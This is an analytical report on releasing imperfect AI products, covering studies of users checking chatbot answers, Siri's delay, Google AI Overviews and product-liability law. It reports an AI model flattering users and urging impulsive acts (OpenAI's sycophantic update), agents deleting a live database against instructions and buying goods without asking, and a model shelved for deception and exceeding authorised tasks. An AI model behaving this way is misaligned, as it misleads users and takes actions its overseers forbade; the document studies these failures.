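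In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave three right answers and three wrong ones. A button on each page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited. Eighty-two participants looked at an outside source other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

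Participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less in both cases, and they were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The checking pattern suggests that many people decide whether to check before they see anything suspicious in the answer. A company that relies on users to check answers would then have some customers who catch many errors and others who catch almost none, and an average catch rate would hide the second group.

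Visiting more web pages did not predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, so this result may not apply to ordinary questions. But they cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) with medical questions, in which searching made people with an AI assistant more accurate, but they still did worse overall than people without one.

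The chatbot's tone also mattered. Half of the participants got a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of participants who got the neutral version. A friendlier product may therefore need a lower error rate to be as safe as a neutral one.

### Learning a tool's limits

Supporters of early release can reply that these are mostly users' first encounters with a tool, and that people learn what it is bad at. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people do learn this if someone tells them the right answers.

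In the largest of the four experiments that test this, 420 psychology students answered science and logic questions, then got advice from an AI on five of them. On the first four, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer. This was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows the share who kept their correct answer.

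| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, student told the right answers | 33% | 79% |
| Conversation, student not told | 62% | 52% |
| Hint, student told the right answers | 75% | 94% |
| Hint, student not told | 81% | 84% |

Students who learned that the adviser had been wrong four times became much harder to mislead. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how easily they were misled. Trust also started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, so users tend to trust a new product from the start.

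The AI adviser was instructed to persuade, so unintended errors from an ordinary assistant may be easier to resist. But the top left figure shows a problem for any product that is usually right. Students who had seen the adviser give four correct answers were the least likely to catch the error in its fifth, even though they had known the right answer.

Improving a model can lower the share of errors that users catch, because they may check its answers less carefully. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and users catch 90% of its errors, they miss an error in one of every 200 answers. If a better version is wrong only 1% of the time but users catch only half of its errors, they still miss one in every 200 answers. The new version gives more right answers, but the harm from missed errors is the same.

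Whether users get feedback depends on the product. Someone who follows a recipe tastes the result that evening. Someone who asks how to fill in a tax form may not hear about a mistake for a year, and someone who asks for a historical date may never find out that it was wrong.

### Warnings, links and stated confidence

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Students in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues read that "The advisor may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. In the second experiment, nobody told the students the right answers, and an adviser that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 89% of them on a question they were unsure about. Every student saw the notice, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, but it wasn't enough to prevent this. In classification tasks, a general warning has made people less likely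 to adopt an AI's errors, though they still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

Specific information about accuracy seems to work better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying. With a poor AI adviser, they did worse than they would have alone, but they recovered when the researchers told them how accurate the adviser was. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew its accuracy. A company can use this approach only if it has measured its product's accuracy on the kind of question the user is asking.

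Participants rarely followed the chatbot's links to sources in the one experiment here that tracked them, by Yazan and colleagues. The links always worked, but they made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. Many people preferred to run their own search. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), which examines showing search results beside an AI's answers, warns that the results can mislead users when they are inaccurate or match what the user already believes.

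Stated confidence can help users if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests this with a simple task, judging which colour has the most dots. Four of its five AI assistants were right 66% of the time. The fifth was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Suppose a person is right half the time on the questions where the fifth assistant is unsure. They would get about 78% right (55% plus half of the other 45%) by following it when it is confident and deciding alone otherwise. Someone who always followed one of the other assistants would get 66%.

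Few products can offer confidence scores that good. Most agents in the Princeton group's airline test had poor ones, and showing customers scores like those could make things worse by giving them a reason not to check.

Reminding people of the cost of an error helped a little. When participants in the film experiments had to ask for the AI's advice, those with money at stake and a reminder at every question asked for it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% of people without AI. Many products ask the user to confirm before sending an email or making a payment. None of these experiments tested that step, so its effect on the catch rate is uncertain.

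### Where a company can rely on its users

People can also be too suspicious. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public identified aeroplanes using a guide and an algorithm's advice. They followed wrong advice in only 9% of trials, and rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. They could check the advice quickly by comparing the picture with the guide. This is the best evidence here that users can protect themselves when they have the means to check at hand.

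Programming and writing assistants share some of this advantage. Programmers can see within seconds that code has crashed, and those who see this often get the kind of feedback that made students more careful. People who reread a draft of their own email know what they meant to say. Users plausibly catch a high share of these errors, though none of these experiments measured it. The share is probably lower for code that runs but calculates the wrong discount, or for an invented statistic in an otherwise good draft.

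For some products, such as one that suggests lines for a birthday poem, a missed error does so little harm that it hardly matters how often users catch errors.

The evidence is worst for products whose answers users can't judge, such as medical assistants. Professional reviewers don't fully solve this problem. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones didn't significantly improve them. Experienced doctors may do better, but a company that promises human review should find out how many errors its own reviewers catch.

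The share of errors that reviewers catch takes much less testing to measure than the rate of a very rare failure. If reviewers catch about 62% of errors, a trial with 300 planted errors, spread over many people, will measure that share to within about six percentage points. People may be more careful when they know they are in a trial, so the company should treat the result as an upper estimate and look separately at people who never check.

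## What happened when companies released or held back

Companies have had to decide whether to release products without knowing all the ways they would fail or how many errors users would catch. Apple announced in March 2025 that it was delaying a new version of its assistant, Siri, and released it 18 months later, which gave it time to build a better product. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests, then withdrew it within days because of a problem that a trial with a small group of users had not revealed.

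The public record is biased towards failure. Air Canada's chatbot made the news for misinforming one passenger about a refund, but a chatbot that answers routine questions correctly doesn't. Decisions to hold back are even harder to see. The public knows about Siri's delay because Apple had already advertised the features, but a company that drops a bad product during testing leaves no public record. The known cases can help show which checks missed a problem, but not how often releases go wrong.

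### Apple's Siri

In June 2024, Apple demonstrated a more capable Siri that would find information in a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks in apps. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, later said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that the company had a working version at the time and that he had been confident of releasing it by December, or by spring at the latest. But Bloomberg reported that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it that autumn, according to Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*. These accounts could both be true if the software handled the requests in the demonstration but failed on many others.

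Apple advertised the new Siri for several months from the launch of the iPhone 16 in September 2024. In March 2025 it said the features would take longer than it had thought (TidBITS, *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri*, 2025), and it withdrew the advertisements. Willison's *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (2025) quotes Bloomberg's account of a leaked staff meeting that month. Robby Walker, a senior manager on Siri, told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. He added that competitors "might have launched" the features "in this state or worse".

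At that rate, someone who makes ten requests a day would see two or three of them fail. Willison called this unacceptable for a consumer product. The value formula is less strict. Even if users noticed none of the failures, an assistant that succeeds 80% of the time would do more good than harm overall as long as the harm from a failure is less than four times the benefit of a success. If it succeeds two-thirds of the time, the limit is twice the benefit. A song that doesn't play is well within that limit, but a wrong arrival time for a relative's flight probably isn't. Someone who favours release where errors do little harm could have argued for launching the music controls and holding back the search through people's email.

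Apple held back all the delayed features. Federighi told Tom's Guide that engineers had spent months getting the first design to work with more apps and improving its search, but it never reached the quality customers expected. More time on it would not have helped, so Apple moved to a second design. In June 2024, Apple had relied on a convincing demonstration instead of measuring how well the assistant handled the full range of apps and requests.

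Apple gave the rebuilt version, Siri AI, to developers in June and promised users a beta, or test version, later in the year (Apple, 2026). According to PhoneArena, the beta arrived in September in English only, with five more languages due in October. Users have to turn it on themselves and can go back to the old assistant, now called Siri Classic. Apple thus held the product back first, as supporters of that approach recommend, and then released it in stages to deal with the failures that remained.

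Reviewers mostly liked the result. The technology writer David Pogue put 125 requests to the released version. In a follow-up, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), he called it far better than people think and wrote that he had largely stopped opening apps. In *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Snell agreed that it works, calling it quite good but imperfect. Pogue chose the requests himself, so his results don't measure the error rate the public would see. Even a perfect score on 125 independent tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.4%, by the rule of three.

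Some people found the new Siri worse at the simple jobs they already used it for. In *Siri is broken*, davep (2026) reports that setting timers and reminders by speaking to a watch used to be almost instant. After the update, a request took about 20 seconds if it worked, and more often it failed. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, praises the new version but reports that it takes several seconds to pause audio. These are only two users, but their experiences suggest that any replacement product needs to be tested on the tasks people relied on the old one for.

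A complaint in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) shows how an error in a low-stakes task can go unnoticed. A shopper asked Siri to tick items off a grocery list and then read out what was left, and discovered only at home that Siri had left some items out. An incomplete list sounds just like a complete one, whereas a user whose lamp stays dark knows at once that the request failed. The shopper repeated the request many times and got the same incomplete answer, so Apple's engineers could probably reproduce the failure.

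By November, Siri AI was still in beta with no date for a full launch. These reviews and complaints include no update to Apple's earlier figure of two-thirds to 80%, so they can't show how much the delay improved reliability. The delay clearly led to a more useful product. Some of the gain came from progress outside Apple, since the new assistant runs on models based on Google's Gemini (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). But Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, considers those models well behind the best available. He attributes Siri AI's usefulness to its being built into the phone, its knowledge of the user's own information and its access to apps.

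The most visible cost to Apple was a $250 million settlement, which it agreed to in May 2026 without admitting fault. The lawsuit claimed that Apple's advertising had misled people who bought iPhones between June 2024 and March 2025. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* reports that about 36 million owners are eligible for payments of $25 to $95 per device. Divided among all of them, the settlement comes to about $7 each before lawyers' fees, so payments of $25 or more are possible only if most owners don't claim.

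Apple incurred that expense because it promised the features too early. If it had waited to announce them until the assistant worked, it could have delayed the assistant just as long without facing this claim. The harm from the delay itself is harder to measure. Customers went without the features for 18 months after the announcement, and some may have used a competitor's assistant that was no more reliable than the one Apple had rejected.

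### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, it might have encouraged someone angry with a colleague to send a message they would regret.

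The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company ran four kinds of checks before the release:

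| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No obstacle to release |
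| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly targeted misuse. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release.

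Some expert testers were concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against good results from the automated tests and the user trial, and released the model. It now calls this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting those results over the people who had talked to the model.

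Such warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel that something is slightly off about an update that turns out to be fine. Suppose they feel this about 20 of every 100 updates, and two of those 20 are harmful. Stopping for every such warning would delay 18 good updates to catch two bad ones. That would still be worthwhile for changes to a chatbot's personality, because a week's delay does users little harm, but less worthwhile for urgent security fixes.

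The user trial is the most troubling part for supporters of staged release. It was supposed to reveal problems before the update reached everyone, but it measured whether people liked the model, and people liked being flattered. User ratings had also helped cause the fault. A trial that relies on approval will tend to miss any failure that users enjoy, however many people take part. Asking participants a week later whether they had acted on the model's advice, and how it turned out, might have revealed more. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, similarly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

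Supporters of staged release can point out that OpenAI corrected the model faster than a maker of cars or medicines could recall a faulty product. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

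But OpenAI went from a small trial to a full release in two days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If it had given the update to 1% of those users for a week, about 5 million people would have received it, which is probably enough for the same complaints to surface with far fewer people exposed.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trial looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly, which could reveal things that a count of thumbs-up ratings doesn't. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

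### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results in the United States. Users soon shared summaries that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from a joke on a forum, and the rock advice came from a satirical website. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained at the end of the month that the system had misinterpreted some web pages and presented jokes as real advice, especially on questions that few serious pages discuss. Google then limited the summaries' use of satire and forum posts and tried to detect nonsensical questions.

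Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before its answer became famous, so a test built from past searches would probably have missed the error. This supports the argument that some failures appear only after release. But the rarity of the question doesn't excuse the underlying fault, because a tester who suspected that the system couldn't recognise satire could have checked by writing questions that satirical articles answer.

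Fixing these mistakes did not show how often ordinary summaries are wrong. The best measurement in 2026 comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that studied the summaries at the request of the *New York Times*. Its software entered the questions from SimpleQA, the factual test that Kalai and colleagues also used, into Google and recorded each summary and the passages it linked to. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether each summary answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked passages supported every claim in the summary.

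Oumi ran the study in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The table combines Oumi's results with figures from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The 54% is calculated from the two figures above it.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
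| Correct summaries that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Summaries both correct and fully supported | About 54% | 39% |

The error rate fell from 15% to 9%, but the summaries became harder to check. The linked pages fully support fewer than half of Gemini 3's correct summaries. Missing support is also a weak sign of an error. Of every 100 summaries, 52 are correct but not fully supported, and 9 are wrong. Someone who rejected every summary with an unsupported claim would throw out at least five or six correct summaries for each wrong one.

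This weakens a common argument for early release, that search is a good place for a fallible model because the sources are one click away. Most people don't click, and those who do may not find what they need. Oumi's standard is strict, though. If a summary gives the right date for a singer's first album and links to a page that confirms it, one unsupported remark about her birthplace still counts against the summary.

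Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers a version it has checked itself, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions, so errors in the answer key probably don't change the result much.

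The objection about real searches is stronger. OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be difficult, whereas many people use Google to look up the weather or find a shop. The Decoder calculates that a 9% error rate would produce millions of wrong answers an hour at Google's scale, but this assumes that everyday searches are as hard as the test. The true rate could be much lower, though it could be higher for some questions, such as those about rare illnesses.

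Oumi's results also call for caution because it sells tools for building models like the one it used as a judge, and it checked only a small sample of the judgements by hand. It also had to guess what material Google's model had received. If the model drew on parts of a page beyond the linked passage, it may have had support for claims that Oumi marked as unsupported, although a user who followed the link would have had trouble finding that support. The 91% figure is already out of date because Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May (The Deep View, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

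### Whether measurement would have given warning

Rabanser and colleagues open their paper on AI agents with three failures. New York City's chatbot for business owners gave advice that would have broken the law if followed. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A few months earlier, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without asking him.

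According to the paper, all three systems had been rated reasonably capable in internal assessments. Rabanser and colleagues use the cases to argue that companies should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Such measurements would have been more useful as a warning in some cases than in others.

Operator is the strongest case for pre-release tests. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure, since it had built in a rule that the agent must ask before buying anything. If Operator ignored that rule in at least one order in 100, a test of 300 varied orders would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem. The Princeton group's airline test checks for very similar financial mistakes. Operator's failure was also the least harmful of the three, because the charge was small and Fowler could see it.

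The Replit failure is harder to catch by testing. If an agent deleted a database once in 10,000 sessions, running the 26 airline tasks five times each (130 runs) would have about a 1.3% chance of showing it. But the same runs would almost certainly reveal an agent that breaks lesser rules 6% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did. A company that saw this result would know that a written instruction is weak protection for anything valuable. It could then keep a backup and deny the agent permission to delete live data. Engineers already take both precautions with human programmers, so they could have taken them here without measuring anything.

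The proposed consistency score would have been misleading for New York's chatbot. Ten journalists asked it the same question, and all ten got wrong answers. A chatbot that is wrong every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The city needed a much simpler test, an ordinary check of accuracy on the questions that the product's users would ask. A lawyer who knew the city's rules could have written 100 common questions from business owners and marked the answers.

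Hindsight also makes the warnings look more useful than they would have been. Anyone who knows that an agent deleted a database can name a measurement that would have warned of it. Suppose 100 companies had released agents and a reliability test had flagged 60 of them, including the three that later made headlines. The test would have caught all three failures, but acting on it would also have held back 57 products that did no notable harm. In 2025 nearly all agents had weaknesses of the kind Rabanser and colleagues describe, so a warning about reliability would have applied to most of the market.

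Testing their argument fairly would require pre-release scores for products that failed badly and for similar products that didn't. If low scores were much more common among the failures, companies would have good reason to treat a low score as a warning. Three well-known failures can't provide this evidence, because nobody selected comparable successes. They do support the narrower recommendation to test a product on its customers' questions and to limit what it can do when it breaks a rule.

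### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (September 2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These tests examine whether a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. Operator's purchase of eggs was a similar fault in a far less capable model.

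In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, and it released the GPT-4o update because of good results elsewhere. Seventeen months later, poor results in such tests were enough for it to hold back a major model. This fits the promise OpenAI made after the sycophancy episode, although other events in 2026, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face, gave it further reasons to be strict. It also weakens the claim that a company under commercial pressure will never hold back a product that is nearly ready.

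OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers seem to have waited only about a month longer than planned for a new model. Apple's customers waited 18 months for Siri after the announced delay. Holding back a model causes fairly little delay for customers when the developer has another version close behind.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was right, because the model never reached the public. The decision prevented real harm if the model would have deceived customers and exceeded its authority, but it needlessly denied customers a better model for a month if the model behaved badly only in artificial tests. OpenAI can get some indirect evidence by comparing test results with real behaviour for the models it does release. If the alignment tests predict misbehaviour well for those models, they deserve more trust when their results stop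 a release.

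## What the law expects and who pays for errors

Courts usually decide who pays after a chatbot has caused harm, and the law seldom decides before release whether it is good enough to sell. When nobody has worked out how a product can fail, liability rules determine whether the seller or the affected customer bears the loss from an unexpected failure.

Under a negligence rule, the seller pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, the seller pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it was careful. The claimant still has to show a defect, and one wrong answer doesn't necessarily make a chatbot defective.

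### Two tests of a defective product

American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, argue that ChatGPT is defective under this test.

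For a chatbot that is usually right, the result depends on what people expect of it. The seller can argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The claimant can reply that a long run of good answers leads people to expect another, as it did with the students whose AI adviser had been right four times. The test may therefore be harder for a better product to pass, because users have more reason to rely on it. Because the test concerns safety rather than accuracy, it is about errors that could injure or kill someone, such as advice to wait a day with diabetic ketoacidosis, and not harmless ones such as a wrong release date for a film.

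Under the second test, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced the danger with a safer design at a reasonable cost. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million medical questions a year, and one answer in 100,000 leads to an injury that costs $20,000. The yearly harm is 100 injuries, or $2 million. An extra check on every answer would prevent two thirds of the injuries, saving about $1.33 million. The check would cost $600,000, made up of $100,000 in computing and $500,000 in lost value from withholding a million good answers worth 50 cents each. A claimant would have a strong case that the seller should have added it. If injuries were ten times rarer, the check would save only $133,000, and the seller could reasonably leave it out.

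The National Law Review points out that this test fits language models badly, because nobody can trace an output to a particular piece of programming. That matters less if the safer design is a filter, a second check or a referral to a doctor, because an expert can measure how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers with and without the safeguard, and doesn't have to explain any particular answer.

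### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

Many errors cost people money without injuring them, and claimants in those cases usually rely on other rules. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

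Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

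The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares listed in the decision put the damages $20 higher, because the tribunal made two slips in its arithmetic.)

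The well-known Air Canada decision leaves several questions open. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that produced its terms might do better. The tribunal did not say how accurate a chatbot has to be. Air Canada gave no information about its chatbot, so the tribunal did not know whether it ran on a language model, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out.

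### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability for defects covers products, so software companies often argue that they provide a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida rejected that argument as a complete defence. Megan Garcia had sued over the death of her teenage son Sewell, who killed himself after long conversations with chatbots that played characters.

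Courts generally don't treat ideas, information or words as products. The Florida court therefore separated what the characters said from how the company had designed the app. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about such design defects. The company also argued that free-speech law protected the chatbots' output, but the court was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage.

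This reasoning leaves it unclear whether the law covers ordinary wrong answers. If a model states the wrong dose of a medicine, the error is in information, so someone harmed by it would probably have to base their claim on a design choice, such as the lack of a check on medical answers.

The court stated its rule clearly, but it ruled early in the case, when it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled before the court could decide whether they were, and no trial or appeal has tested the rule. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling established. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as extending product law from social media to chatbots, while Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* considers the product question still open.

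Two rulings in 2026 were procedural. In February, a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing its "sycophantic design". The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside one in a state court. A newer case is closer to an everyday error. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's claim that wrong medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

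### Whether a warning protects the seller

In May 2025, OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, partly because it had warned users. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes the case. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

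The court rejected the claim for three reasons. A reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

The second reason bears on the decision to release. According to the ABA Journal, Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". The judge answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. She reasoned that otherwise any company operating a language model would have to pay for every error, however hard it worked to prevent errors. She also relied on unchallenged evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. Goldman sees a difficulty with this because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which a court will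 judge it.

The warning mattered in *Walters* because the reader heeded it, whereas Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money. Neither case decides what happens when a customer sees a general notice but still believes a wrong answer, as people in the experiments on warnings often did, and is harmed as a result. Tedone (2026) expects the reasoning in *Walters* to weaken as people come to rely on AI. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google could test that reasoning on facts less favorable to the company. According to the law firm Benesch, he sued in October 2025 over a chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault.

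A notice can help a seller even if nobody reads it. Under the Florida law that the court applied in *Garcia*, someone who never read a product's warning can't win a claim that the warning was inadequate.

### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives less weight to warnings. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software, including AI used over the internet, counts as a product. The seller is liable even when not at fault if the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and no contract can exclude that liability.

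The explanatory notes in the European Union's adopted *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) state that warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a seller can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the notes also exclude information, such as e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is information, like a mistake in a book, or unsafe behaviour by software.

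The directive compensates people only for certain kinds of damage: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and the loss of data not used for work. Its effect on errors like those described earlier would be:

| Error | Does the damage qualify? |
|---|---|
| A user follows advice on medicine and falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |
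| An agent deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, as loss of private data |
| An agent deletes a company's live database | No, because the data are professional |
| A chatbot misstates a refund policy | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An agent buys eggs without permission | No, for the same reason |

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the burden can shift. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI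 works. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The new rules remove that defence when the defect comes from software or updates the manufacturer still controls, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers controls it for as long as the company offers it. If an update like OpenAI's sycophantic one caused psychological illness, the company could not defend itself by showing that the earlier version was safe.

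Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules until they are substantially modified, which can happen through an update. Unless other safety law sets the threshold, an update counts as a substantial modification only if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee and also creates or increases a danger. It will often be debatable whether switching to a new language model meets the threshold.

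A company escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the company controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. This defence is especially relevant to failures that nobody has yet identified. A seller might argue that no feasible test would have revealed a failure that occurs once in ten million answers. A claimant could reply that everyone knows models produce false statements, so the defect was the missing safeguard. The defence also weakens once the first users report the failure. Member states may abolish the defence for some products.

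Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that consultation on a draft had ended in November but the government had not yet put a bill to parliament. Since a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country adopts it into national law, Austrian claimants may have to use the old rules for a while.

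National contract and negligence law still governs claims for purely financial loss. The EU planned a separate law to make claims over AI easier but withdrew it. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over bringing it back.

### Whether liability makes staged release fair

Liability offers an answer to the objection that staged release harms customers so that a company can learn, because a liable company, rather than its customers, pays for the harm. According to the EU directive's notes, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly.

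It also gives the company a reason to release the product gradually. In the earlier example, a company that paid $500 for each harmful answer would pay about $3,500 for the small trial and $5 million a day after release to 10 million users. It would want to find and fix the problem while the product still had few users. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators make a similar argument about incentives.

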